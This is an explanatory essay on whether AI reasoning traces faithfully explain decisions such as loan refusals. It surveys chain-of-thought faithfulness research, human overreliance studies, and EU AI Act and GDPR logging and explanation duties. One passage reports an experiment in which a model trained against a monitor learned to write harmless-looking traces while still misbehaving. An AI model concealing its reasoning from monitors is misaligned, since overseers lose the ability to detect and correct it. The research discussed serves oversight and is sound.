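METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, makes the best case for traces in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). It argues that the usual hints are too easy. A model can use a hint like "the answer is A" without writing anything down, so there is little reason to expect the hint in the trace. But it has to use the text for reasoning that is too complex to do in one pass.

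METR tested this with difficult mathematics problems that the models had failed in all ten attempts. It replaced multiple choice with open answers, so that the models could not guess, and added one of 131 clues to each problem. Some clues stated the answer plainly, while others required work, such as counting the characters in a phrase and adding 4,002. METR measured how well the models could decipher each clue without writing out any reasoning.

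METR examined 21,272 runs in which the models needed written reasoning to use the clue. In three of them, the trace plausibly neither showed the main steps nor mentioned the clue. METR also had another model read the traces, without seeing the clues, and judge whether the first model had used one. This detector identified 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and correctly classified 96.2% of those that didn't. The detector was almost as accurate on clues that the models could use without any written reasoning.

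The result depends partly on a generous definition of faithfulness. METR counted a trace as faithful if it showed every major step, even if it gave a false account of where the information came from. In one illustration of a trace that passes, the model says it was told in a dream to multiply 8 by 2, then adds 7 and gives the answer the clue pointed to. When METR checked only whether the trace mentioned the clue, the models did not mention it reliably, even when the clue was complex. METR also had to use an unnatural prompt to get the models to use the clues consistently, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet normally ignored many of them.

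The generous definition makes sense for METR's purpose because METR wants to know whether a developer could catch a model planning sabotage, and a plan remains visible even if the model misreports where the plan came from. A bank, by contrast, needs to catch both arithmetic errors and discrimination. Working out a customer's debts, income and repayments may take many steps, and an error there may well show up in the trace, but a model may associate an address with poor borrowers without writing any steps. METR's strongest evidence therefore applies more to the arithmetic than to the discrimination.

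Li and colleagues found that the models' internal commitment and the written answer tended to be less well aligned in the settings where step-by-step reasoning improved accuracy most. This doesn't contradict METR's findings, because METR looked at the content of the steps rather than their timing, and chose tasks the models could not do without reasoning. Someone would still have to test whether the trace is a reliable account on a particular task, because the fact that reasoning helps on that task is not enough to establish it.

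People rationalise too, and a loan officer's account of a refusal may be no truer than a model's. But Barez and colleagues argue that in critical fields we can cross-examine people against documents and other evidence, while users often accept traces without any such check. They add that training can teach models to conceal. In one experiment, developers rewarded a model for traces that looked harmless to a monitor, and it learned to produce them while still misbehaving. A company that trained its lending model to give respectable reasons could get a similar result.

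Training can also help. Jia and colleagues trained models in a way that discouraged going directly from prompt to answer, and found that the models disclosed their shortcuts more often. The models were fairly small and were tested on mathematics and programming tasks, so it is too early to expect the same of a lending assistant.

### What can the investigator conclude?

Barez and colleagues don't treat every unfaithful trace as worthless. They distinguish three failures and say what each leaves standing:

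| Failure | Example | How to detect it | What the trace is still good for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias-driven rationalisation | A hint decides the answer, and the trace argues for it on other grounds | Plant hints or reorder the options | Nothing as an explanation: it is "actively misleading" |
| Silent error correction | The trace gives a triangle's long side as 16, then uses the correct 13 without comment | Read the steps for inconsistencies | Partly useful: the answer is right, though the written route may be wrong |
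| Latent shortcut | The model uses a memorised pattern, and the trace describes a textbook method | Inspect the model's internals | Useful if someone validates it: it leaves things out but isn't false |

The table helps a researcher who has run the tests, but the investigator has only one trace. A rationalisation can read as smoothly as a sound argument for an answer the model reached by a shortcut. Using the second row also requires someone to know the right answer.

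Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *FaithCoT-Bench*, examined whether anyone can judge if a single trace is faithful. Two experts labelled more than 1,000 traces, looking for signs such as skipped steps and selective explanation. They judged 185 of the 790 traces that led to correct answers to be unfaithful, and 189 of the 393 that led to wrong answers to be faithful. Whether an answer is correct therefore does not establish whether its trace is faithful. The experts agreed closely with each other, but they were working from the text, so they could not have spotted a factor that a coherent trace left out.

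If one of the forty sentences states that the customer lives in a district with many defaults, the model wrote that before recommending refusal, and the bank has to explain why. The sentence gives the investigator a strong lead, but it doesn't yet prove that the address changed the recommendation. If the trace lists the customer's employment as seven months and the file lists it as seven years, the investigator has found an error, whether or not the trace is faithful.

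If the trace doesn't mention the address, the investigator has learned very little about whether the address affected the recommendation. The sentence about employment doesn't show that employment decided the case, either. To find out, someone has to run a counterfactual test on each, changing only that detail. If the recommendation changes with the address, then the address affected it, even though the trace doesn't mention it.

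## Do people judge AI decisions better when they can read the reasoning?

An investigator can rerun the loan case with a different address, but on the day of the refusal the loan officer has only the recommendation, the reasoning display and the customer's file. The officer can make two mistakes: accepting a bad recommendation or rejecting a good one. A display that makes people more willing to accept any recommendation will increase the first mistake and reduce the second, so an experiment has to count the two separately.

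Researchers knew about this problem before chatbots were common. In 2021, Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people agree with an AI's recommendation more often, whether or not it was correct. That year, Buçinca and colleagues tested *cognitive forcing*, which makes people think before they can accept advice, for instance by committing to their own answer first. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) summarises this literature as showing that forcing can reduce overreliance but takes effort, and that the value of an explanation depends on that effort. Vasconcelos and colleagues argued in 2023 that people weigh the effort of checking an explanation against what they gain from it, so an explanation reduces overreliance only if it makes checking easy enough. Later experiments with language models mostly fit that account.

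### Readers who can't work out the answer

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 US adults difficult factual questions and answers from a fictional AI system, half of them wrong. When the answer was wrong, 78.2% of people accepted it without an explanation and 82.8% accepted it with one. Explanations also raised acceptance of right answers, from 67.2% to 78.2%. People who saw an explanation were much less likely to say they would ask a follow-up question.

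Those explanations gave reasons to believe the answer and were not reasoning traces. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, did test traces. They recruited high-school graduates, who knew enough science to follow an explanation but probably not enough to solve the problems, which came from an engineering entrance exam. Each person judged eight AI answers, four of them wrong, and earned a bonus for each correct judgement. There were 25 people in each of five groups:

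| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Reasoning summary | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| After-the-fact explanation arguing for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| After-the-fact arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% |

According to the paper's abstract, traces increase acceptance regardless of correctness, but the paper's figures show an increase only for right answers. People shown a trace accepted just as many wrong answers as people shown no explanation. People shown arguments for and against an answer accepted the fewest wrong answers, but the groups were so small that the seven-point gap could be due to chance.

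A display can also look better than it is. Suppose the AI were right nine times in ten and people accepted answers at the rates in the table. Readers of the one-sided explanation would then judge about 71% of answers correctly, against 59% for readers who saw only the answer. A bank that measured only overall accuracy would count this as a success, even though readers of the explanation would accept more of the wrong answers.

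Readers' opinions did not help identify the problem. They rated the one-sided explanation as helpful for understanding how the AI reached its answer in 83% of cases, even though a different model wrote it after the AI had answered. They rated the trace as helpful least often, in 56.5% of cases.

### Doctors

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) report the most encouraging result for displayed reasoning in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 cases each from a short description and one or more scans. One group worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, its five most likely diagnoses, or a diagnosis with a step-by-step explanation. The group with the step-by-step explanation scored 12.2 percentage points higher than the group without AI, and 7.2 points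 higher than the group that saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation.

Part of that gain came from better advice, since GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it explained its steps and in 75% when it gave only a diagnosis. When the researchers looked only at cases where GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format, the step-by-step explanation had no significant effect. A separate analysis that adjusted for GPT-4's errors still favoured the explanation, so the evidence that it helps in itself is mixed.

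Radiologists followed 30.4% of GPT-4's wrong diagnoses when they saw its reasoning steps, 63% to 80% when they saw a list of five possible diagnoses, and 25% to 31% when they saw only one diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues think the steps helped radiologists notice when GPT-4 was wrong. That is plausible compared with the list, but the steps had no visible advantage over a diagnosis alone. The researchers suggest that the list did badly because five named options make it harder to think of a sixth.

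Other trials, reviewed in *AI Consilium* (2026), are less encouraging. Jabbour and colleagues found that systematically biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate and that visual explanations did not undo the harm. Umerenkov and colleagues found that physicians agreed more with a diagnosis when a language model explained it, although the explanations contained a non-trivial number of errors.

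### When is checking cheap?

With a link to the employment record, the officer can check the seven months in seconds. If the display shows only that the customer's "overall profile suggests elevated risk", the officer has to reassess the whole application to check that claim, and a busy officer may instead judge it by how professional it sounds.

Kim and colleagues found signs of both kinds of reading. One wrong answer stated that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but its explanation gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, so readers could catch the mistake by comparing the two numbers. People accepted 69.7% of wrong answers whose explanations contradicted themselves like this, compared with 83.3% of wrong answers with consistent explanations.

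Links to sources also helped. Without an explanation, they reduced acceptance of wrong answers from 78.2% to 68.2%, but adding an explanation raised it back to 76.9%. When the AI was wrong, people who opened a link reached the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but didn't open them. People who opened links also spent about twice as long on each question, and 189 of the 308 people never opened one. Because people chose whether to click, some of the difference may be due to more careful people being more likely to open links.

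A source can mislead even someone who reads it. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 46 physicians working in dermatology answered 16 questions each. They first answered on their own, then saw the AI's answer with passages from textbooks and guidelines. After judging whether each passage supported the AI's answer, they could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but abandoned 23 right ones.

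In 48 cases, the physician's first answer was right and the AI's was wrong. When none of the passages seemed to support the AI, physicians kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases. When at least one did, they kept it in only 8 of 23. These physicians had already committed to an answer, which is a form of cognitive forcing, and they had read the evidence. They could still be misled because a passage can be about the right disease or drug without establishing that the answer is correct.

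The numbers are small, and no group saw the AI's answer without citations, so the study can't show that the citations caused the physicians to defer to the AI. Still, a link in a loan display should lead to the entry that confirms or refutes the claim, which the bank's general policy on employment would not do.

### Finding the flaw in the reasoning

An officer who reads the whole trace may still miss an error, especially a missing step. *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 800 crowd workers. Each read one AI judgement about whether behaviour in a pictured scene was morally acceptable, along with the reasoning for it. Some of the reasoning contained a planted error. Readers reported an error in 69% of the passages with a contradiction and 66.3% of those with an invented detail, but only 39.4% of those with a missing step. They also reported errors in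 15.5% of the sound passages.

Confident wording made readers less likely to report errors. They reported errors in 40.5% of passages with phrases like "without doubt", compared with 50.4% of those with words like "perhaps". Readers who missed an error trusted the system about as much as readers of sound reasoning did. Everyone in the study saw some reasoning, so we can't tell from it whether people would have judged better without any.

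People's difficulty noticing missing steps is a problem for a loan customer whose address affected the decision but doesn't appear in the trace. Park and colleagues also found that omissions were the most common error in reasoning that models produced without any tampering.

Readers are even worse at telling which sentences in a trace influenced later ones. In Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg's *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (2025), 80 university graduates read traces from two open-weight models solving simple maths problems. The researchers had deleted earlier sentences one at a time to see which deletions changed a later sentence. For each later sentence, participants had to pick the influential one from four candidates. They were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% expected from guessing. In one example, the sentence "Hmm, let me break this down step by step"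 affected a later one that gave the length of each sprint as 60 metres, but the sentence that had already given that distance did not.

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, asked a similar question about the final answer, but their judges were language models and not people. They measured how much each step mattered by having the original model finish the problem 50 times from just before the step and 50 times from just after it:

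importance of a step = share reaching the original answer with the step − share reaching it without the step

In one trace, two sentences began almost identically, both raising a possible error by the model. The first changed nothing, but the second exposed a sign error and raised the share from about 52% to 94%. In the main test, only about 2% of steps clearly shifted the share by more than ten points.

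The judges then tried to identify those steps from the text. The best judge without special training scored only one-ninth to one-sixth of the highest score that measurement noise allowed. Trained judges reached roughly half of the achievable score on traces that ended in a wrong answer, but only 10% to 20% on traces that ended in a right one. All the traces came from small models solving maths problems, so the figures may not carry over to lending, but they are still a reason to distrust any feature that highlights the "key" sentence of a trace. A model that writes reasoning summaries may have the same difficulty choosing what to keep, although Du and colleagues did not test that.

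### Which format works best?

Many traces read as a running narrative. Schröppel (2026), in *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, compared that format with separate steps, each stating its goal and premises and linking back to the steps it relied on. Eighty online participants checked AI solutions to four maths problems, two of which were wrong. Participants found the structured version easier to use and more useful, but judged 62% of the solutions correctly with it, against 68% with the narrative. The difference was not statistically significant. The structured version was about three times as long, which may have cancelled out any benefit.

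In *From "Thinking" to "Justifying"*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) had four models answer yes-or-no questions from law, medicine and finance by stating a conclusion first and then defending it, as lawyers and military officers often learn to do. The models were right 83.9% of the time, compared with 78.6% when they reasoned step by step before answering. Qian and colleagues did not test whether readers judged the answers any better. They expect the format to help reviewers find errors, but warn that it may also make wrong answers more convincing. In Palod and colleagues' experiment, people accepted wrong answers most often when they saw a one-sided explanation, which resembles a defense of a settled conclusion.

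A third format links each claim to its evidence. In *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026), 26 NASA researchers edited AI-written text about scientific papers, once with ordinary citations and once with a tool that matched each claim to evidence and marked unsupported claims. With the tool, their trust in the AI fell from 4.22 to 3.68 on a seven-point scale, but they didn't change more of its text. Many blamed slow software and the time limit of about 20 minutes, and one said the lack of time made them rely on the AI more. If a bank gives officers two minutes per file, they too could trust the AI less without correcting it more, even with good links to the evidence.

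The best-supported option for the loan display is to link each factual claim to the exact entry in the customer's file, provided officers have time to open the links. A short case against the recommendation is also worth testing. There is little reason to add a polished paragraph that argues only for refusal. Satisfaction surveys are a poor way to choose between designs.

None of these experiments involved loan officers or lawyers. The doctors worked on written cases rather than with patients, and neither Spitzer's nor Chanda's group showed them a trace from a reasoning model. A bank would therefore have to test its display on its own officers, using old applications with some recommendations it knows are wrong. Chanda and colleagues recommend reporting results separately for cases where the system is wrong. For the bank, that means counting how many bad recommendations officers accept with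 and without the display.

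## What must be logged under the EU AI Act and its draft standards?

The bank needs records from the day of each decision to test a display on old applications or to rerun a refusal with a different address. The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, will require some of these records. The Act was adopted in June 2024, but its logging duties, which cover systems it classes as *high-risk*, do not apply yet.

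An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed these requirements. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and unprepared national authorities, which made compliance harder than expected.

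### Which systems, and from when?

Annex III of the Act lists uses that make a system high-risk, including assessing whether a person is creditworthy. The logging duties for these systems start on 2 December 2027. A provider can claim an exemption if its system poses no significant risk, but it must document that assessment. An assistant that recommends refusing loans is unlikely to qualify.

Medical devices come under Annex I, which lists products that already have their own EU safety laws. AI in these products is high-risk if the product needs a third-party assessment and the AI either serves a safety function or is itself the product. The high-risk rules apply to this group from 2 August 2028, so a diagnostic assistant sold as a medical device would have eight months longer to comply than the lending assistant.

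Some systems may be exempt for much longer. Under the amended Article 111, a system already in use before the relevant date is covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. If the bank introduces its assistant before December 2027, it may have no logging duty under the Act until it makes such a change. One of the Act's recitals equates a significant change with a *substantial modification*, meaning one that the provider did not plan for in its original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. Replacing the model could qualify, but a provider that had planned for routine model updates could argue that it doesn't.

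### What Article 12 asks for

The Omnibus changed the date Article 12, the main logging provision, applies, but not its wording. The current version is on artificialintelligenceact.eu as *Article 12*. A high-risk system must "technically allow" the automatic recording of events throughout its lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, to the provider's monitoring after sale, and to the deployer's monitoring in use. The risks include those to fundamental rights, such as discrimination, as well as physical danger.

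The article specifies what logs must contain for only one kind of system, remote biometric identification, which recognises people at a distance from features such as their faces. Those logs must record the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input data that led to a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result. The article has no such list for lending. *Record keeping*, a guide from aai-institute, advises providers to base what they log on their risk assessment and the system's intended purpose. Two providers of lending assistants could therefore keep quite different records and both believe they comply.

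### Who keeps the logs?

Under the Act, both the provider (Article 19) and the deployer (Article 26(6)) must keep the logs that the system generates automatically, but only those "under their control". They must keep them for a period that suits the system's purpose and is at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. By comparison, the provider must keep technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market, according to the amended text set out in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

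A customer who complains a year after a refusal could find that the company kept the log for only six months. Under the Act, banks must keep AI logs with the documentation that financial services law already requires, and that law may set a longer period. A company outside financial services would have to decide for itself whether a period "appropriate to the intended purpose" should leave time for complaints.

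The Act distinguishes the provider of a general-purpose model from the provider of a high-risk system built on it. If the bank builds its own lending assistant on a rented model, it is both the provider and the deployer of that system, and the model company is a supplier. Article 19 then applies to the bank, while the model company can keep deleting its copy of the reasoning after 30 days.

Article 25(4) gives the bank some leverage. It requires the supplier of a model used in a high-risk system to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the system's provider needs to comply with the Act. Since the Omnibus, breaching this duty can lead to a fine. But the supplier owes the bank only what the bank needs for compliance, so a bank asking for reasoning traces would first have to show that the Act requires it to log them.

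The bank may hold an encrypted copy of the trace that only the model company can open. The articles don't say whether such a copy counts as logs "under their control" when the bank controls the file but not access to its contents. If a national authority makes a reasoned request under Article 21, the provider must give it access to the logs, again only as far as they are under the provider's control. The authority might receive an encrypted block that neither it nor the bank can read.

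### Two unfinished standards

Standards bodies are now drafting the detail that Article 12 leaves out. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) explains how two drafts fit together. ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard, covers the technical side of logging, and prEN 18229-1, a European one, connects that work to the Act. If the European Commission cites a finished European standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities start by assuming that products that follow it meet the corresponding legal requirements (a *presumption of conformity*).

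Neither standard is finished. On 28 May 2026, the European draft went out for a 12-week enquiry, in which national standards bodies vote and comment. ISO/IEC 24970 had reached its final draft by June, and *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the project page of the German standards body DIN, still lists the European version as a final draft. The two European texts are due for publication in May and June 2027, about six months before the first logging duties begin.

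Most of the detailed requirements are not public. DIN sells the European draft from 90.50 euros (*AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026) and the November 2025 version of the international draft from 105.20 euros (*Artificial intelligence*, 2025). The free samples contain the definitions, the general principles and a table of contents.

### Events and harms in the European draft

CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the May 2026 text of prEN 18229-1, defines an event as a change of state "of any type" or a change in a set of circumstances, including an expected change that fails to happen. For example, if a loan officer is supposed to review every refusal and one goes out unreviewed, the missing review is an event that a log could record.

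The draft's examples are mostly about machinery and computing, such as a device switching off or a change in a temperature reading, processor use, prediction accuracy or security status. None resembles a model considering a customer's employment history, though the definition is broad enough to include it.

Providers must choose a level of traceability that suits the system's purpose, using a table that links kinds of harm to logging duties. Under the first row, if any harm the provider has identified would be irreversible, the provider must keep logs until the harm "can be identified and attributed". The free sample ends partway through that row, so only buyers can see the rest of the table.

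Even this one row could matter a good deal to the bank. The draft counts economic interference with fundamental rights as harm, whether or not the person knows about it, so a discriminatory refusal would qualify. It is less clear whether the harm would be irreversible. The bank can reconsider the application, but by then someone else may have bought the house. If the provider treats the harm as irreversible, six months will often be too short, since discrimination may become visible only after an auditor has compared many refusals.

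The draft also has clauses on storing, retaining and protecting logs. The public text gives only their headings, so it is unclear whether a log must reveal tampering or just be hard to tamper with. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a contents list, shows that the paid text includes a table of events to log, which might answer several of the questions in this section.

### What the international draft adds

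In the November 2025 draft of the international standard, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a log may contain time-stamped events, inputs, outputs, decisions, error messages and notes that explain the context. Each entry may have a timestamp, a label for the component that produced it, a code for the type of event and the data.

In ISO standards, "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation and "can" a possibility. The lists of log contents use "can", so the listed items are not required. The requirements are more general. Logging functions shall let people connect related events where risk management requires it and the technology permits, and logs shall represent events accurately. Entries "should" have timestamps.

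Under the draft, providers decide what to record based on risk, and may also consider efficiency. Their technical documentation must explain and justify the criteria for selecting events, so a regulator could ask why a lending assistant's log omits something and expect a written answer. According to the draft's introduction, developers can't fully know what is important to log until a system is running. A bank may therefore discover only from a complaint about a refused loan that it should have been recording how its assistant used addresses, leaving the investigator without that record.

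Its contents list gives three groups of triggers, or events that prompt a log entry. The first, ordinary operation, includes user requests and their outcomes, unusual inputs and software errors. The second, automated monitoring, includes signs of bias and of *model drift*, a change in the model's performance over time. The third covers human oversight, so an officer's override of a recommendation should appear in the log.

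VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), an article by the German technology association, summarises the clauses that the sample omits. Much of the logged information concerns errors: their codes and severity, which operation failed, whether the system tried again, and whether it notified the user. Logs also include timestamps, component identifiers and, where privacy permits, user identifiers. These details would help an engineer find out why the assistant could not fetch a credit file. But a refusal based on the customer's address might produce no error, so it would have to be logged through one of the other triggers.

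VDE reports that organisations should keep logs for the long term only when the law requires it, with secure backups. Internal rules determine who may read, write or delete them. Outsiders can have access if they have permission and can guarantee to store the logs safely and delete them when they no longer need them. An auditing firm would meet those conditions more easily than a loan customer.

An annex provides an *information model*, a sample structure for the data in a log. The model is optional, so following the standard doesn't ensure that an auditor can read two banks' logs with the same software.

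### Does a reasoning trace have to be logged?

Neither Article 12 nor the public parts of the two drafts mention reasoning traces, so any argument that the bank must keep the forty sentences has to rely on more general wording.

Reasoning traces arguably belong in the log. Generating a trace changes the state of the system, which makes it an event under the European draft's definition. The international draft allows logs to contain unstructured data and generated content, and lists communication between a system and its components, such as the model in the bank's assistant, as a possible source. Including traces would also serve the log's purpose, because Article 12 requires logging capabilities that help to identify possible risks to fundamental rights. A trace is evidence of such a risk if it contains the statement that the customer lives in a district with many defaults.

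But an event is different from the text produced during it. A log could record that the model ran at 10:42, used 3,000 reasoning tokens and recommended refusal, without storing the reasoning. Where the legislators wanted particular data in a log, as with biometric matches, they listed it. A provider could also argue that logging the input, output and model version manages the risk more efficiently, given how often traces omit what influenced an answer. A trace may also contain details or speculation about a customer's health or family, which gives the provider a privacy reason not to keep it. The international draft expressly allows privacy to limit what a log contains.

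The current wording better supports the view that there is no general duty to log traces. That argument is weaker if the provider itself relies on the traces. For example, a provider might run a second program that scans each trace for references to the customer's address, and present this to regulators as a safeguard against discrimination. It would then struggle to justify not logging the text the program scanned, or at least the passages that triggered an alert.

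There is a stronger case for logging the reasoning display than the trace. The officer saw the display before deciding, and the international draft lists communication between users and the system as a possible source for logs. To check whether officers accept recommendations too readily, a bank needs the text they read at the time. It can save that text without anyone's permission because the text passed through its own software, but no public provision expressly requires the bank to keep it.

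If a bank runs an open-weight model and its software saves every trace automatically, Article 26(6) may require the bank to keep those traces for at least six months, because it covers logs that the system generates automatically and the deployer controls. The bank could argue that the files contain text and are not a record of events. The international draft would weaken that argument, because its broad description of a log includes information about a system's behaviour recorded for "decision review". The bank might then have to keep traces that it had no duty to record, so a cautious legal department might prefer not to save them at all.

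The Commission could resolve much of this through guidelines. The amended Act provides for guidelines on applying Articles 8 to 15, 25 and 26, which include the logging requirement and the deployer's duty to keep logs. The Commission could use them to clarify whether generated reasoning is a log, and whether a company controls an encrypted copy that it can't open.

### What would the log prove?

The European draft's definition of *traceability* is another reason to doubt that providers must keep traces. For the purposes of Article 12, it means that someone can use the automatic logs to reconstruct how the system was functioning in enough detail to check whether it was operating "in conformity with the version placed on the market" and within its intended purpose. Under the definition, a competent authority or the provider would do this checking. The definition doesn't mention the bank as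 deployer or the customer.

The definition suits a law built on product safety rules. CEN-CENELEC's related draft standard *Artificial intelligence — Quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2025) explains that the Act regulates AI systems as products or parts of products, which must comply when they go on the market. After that, an authority needs to know whether the product in use is still the one the provider assessed, and whether people are using it for its intended purpose.

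The loan customer needs to know whether their address led to the refusal, and a log can provide all the traceability that the definition asks for without showing this. Suppose the model had counted certain addresses against applicants since it went on sale. The log would show the approved version, a complete credit file, an ordinary loan application and no errors. An authority could conclude that the assistant worked as placed on the market and within its purpose.

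Article 12 itself is somewhat broader than this. It doesn't define traceability, and because it covers risks to fundamental rights, a provider might log the results of bias checks. Those results might show that applicants from one district do worse than similar applicants elsewhere. That would give the customer good reason to be suspicious, but a pattern across thousands of applications doesn't establish what happened in any one of them. Article 86 deals separately with an individual's right to an explanation.

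An auditor could still use the log to run a counterfactual test of the individual refusal if the log identified the model version and contained the customer's file. But the draft's definition requires neither the test nor a log containing everything needed to run it.

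## Can a reasoning display meet a legal duty to give reasons?

The AI Act's logging rules offer little to a customer who suspects that their address led to the refusal, but other laws entitle people to reasons. Some require the reasons that actually produced the decision, while others require an account of the system's logic that an ordinary person can follow, or enough information for someone to check the result. A reasoning display can meet one requirement and fail another. For example, "short employment history" is easy to understand, but it's the wrong reason if the system refused the customer because of their address.

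### The GDPR and a ten-euro phone contract

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) places most of its duties on the *controller*, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. The bank is the controller for the loan decision, even though another company supplied the model. Article 22 restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A bank can make such decisions if, for example, the customer explicitly consents, but it must then let the customer obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result. Article 15(1)(h) also requires the bank to give customers who ask "meaningful information about the logic involved".

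Lawyers disagreed for years about whether that phrase gave people a right to an explanation of their own case. The main authority is now *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union. A mobile phone company had refused a customer, identified as CK, a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, a credit assessment company, found CK's finances inadequate.

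Austria's data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic. The company had told CK only that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and it went to court, arguing that trade secrecy protected the rest. It lost in 2019 but still gave CK nothing more. CK then asked a court in Vienna to enforce the ruling.

The Vienna court noticed that the score Dun & Bradstreet had given CK indicated very good credit, yet the assessment behind the refusal had treated CK as unable to pay 10 euros a month. The court reasoned that if people could not check what they were told, any controller could give incorrect information and the right would be useless. Its expert recommended giving CK the personal data used, the formula, the value assigned to CK for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted CK to receive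 a list of scores calculated by the same rule over the surrounding year, to check whether the explanation was accurate.

The Court of Justice held that CK had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data, in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because a person could not readily understand either. Complexity does not excuse the controller from explaining. For a credit profile like CK's, the Court suggested that it might be enough to say how far different personal data would have changed the result.

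The bank therefore could not meet this duty by sending the customer all forty sentences of the trace. Even if they described every step, which a trace does not reliably do, they would be too long and too hard to follow. A two-sentence summary would be short enough, but "actually applied" refers to what the system did. Since displayed reasoning often omits factors that changed the answer, the bank cannot assume that a summary meets this requirement. If the address counted against the customer and the summary mentions only employment, the bank has described a procedure that its assistant did not apply. Dun & Bradstreet's explanation visibly conflicted with the refusal, but this error would be harder to notice because a short employment history is a plausible reason to refuse.

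The Court's suggestion about different data is more useful to the bank because it means reporting the result of a counterfactual test. The bank could tell the applicant, "If you had been in your job for twelve months instead of seven, the assistant would have recommended approval." This is short and clear, and the bank can confirm it without reading the trace. It can still mislead if the bank tests only the factors it is comfortable discussing. For example, the statement about employment could be true even if a different address would also have led to approval.

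The Vienna court had asked whether the information must be full enough for the person to determine whether the decision was really based on it. The Court said the controller must explain what it actually did, but did not expressly give the person a right to the material needed to verify the explanation. The loan customer therefore has a right to a true explanation but may need a regulator or a court to find out whether they received one.

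The customer may also have a right to the trace. The GDPR gives people the right to a copy of the personal data an organisation holds about them, and the Court treated CK's actual credit profile as something CK could request. A stored trace that discusses a customer's job, debts and address seems to be personal data too. The customer could then examine the trace, but it would not prove what influenced the recommendation.

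### Who gets to see a trade secret?

Austrian law had generally denied people access to their data where access would reveal a trade secret. The Court held that the GDPR does not allow such a general exclusion. A controller that claims secrecy must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in each case and decides how much of it the person may see.

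This causes a problem for a bank that rents its model. Suppose the model company says that the trace is a trade secret. The bank can't simply repeat that to the customer, but it can't show the authority the trace either, because its only copy is encrypted. If the model company is the bank's *processor*, an organisation that handles personal data on a controller's behalf, the authority could ask it directly, since the GDPR gives authorities power to obtain information from both controllers and processors. By then, however, the company may have deleted its copy.

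The judgment does not address a controller that cannot read its own system's reasoning. But the Court would not accept complexity as an excuse, so the bank would be unwise to rely on its inability to read that reasoning.

The bank's best defence may be that Article 22 does not apply, because a loan officer made the decision. This works if the officer really considered the application, but it is weaker if officers accept nearly every recommendation after a few seconds. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision when a lender draws strongly on it. An assistant's recommendation is not quite the same, because the recommendation and the final decision both come from within one bank, but a customer could make a similar argument.

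### What the AI Act adds

Article 86 of the AI Act avoids much of that dispute because it covers decisions that a deployer makes on the basis of a high-risk system's output, so the right still applies when a human makes the final decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the affected person must believe that it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can then obtain from the deployer "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it.

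The right in Article 86 covers most of the uses listed in Annex III, including assessing creditworthiness. A patient would not have this right if a diagnostic assistant were high-risk only because it is a medical device.

To explain the assistant's role, the bank needs its event log and the officer's account more than the reasoning display. It could say that the assistant recommended refusal, and that an officer checked the recommendation against the credit file and accepted it. The "main elements" of the decision are harder to identify. The bank can give the officer's reasons if the officer wrote them independently. But if the officer pasted in the display, the bank is presenting generated text as its own reasons without knowing whether they are right.

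Article 86 does not contain the words "actually applied", so the bank could argue that a clear and sincere account of the officer's thinking is enough. The customer would answer that an explanation cannot be meaningful if it omits the factor that produced the recommendation. The customer has the better argument, because the Court of Justice interpreted "meaningful" in the GDPR by asking what a person needs to contest a decision, and someone who doesn't know that their address was used can't object to it. But Article 86 is worded differently from the GDPR, and only the Court can settle the point.

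Article 13 of the Act requires the provider to make a high-risk system transparent enough for the deployer to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider must also supply instructions covering matters such as accuracy, known risks and, where applicable, the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output. The provider does not have to include a reasoning display.

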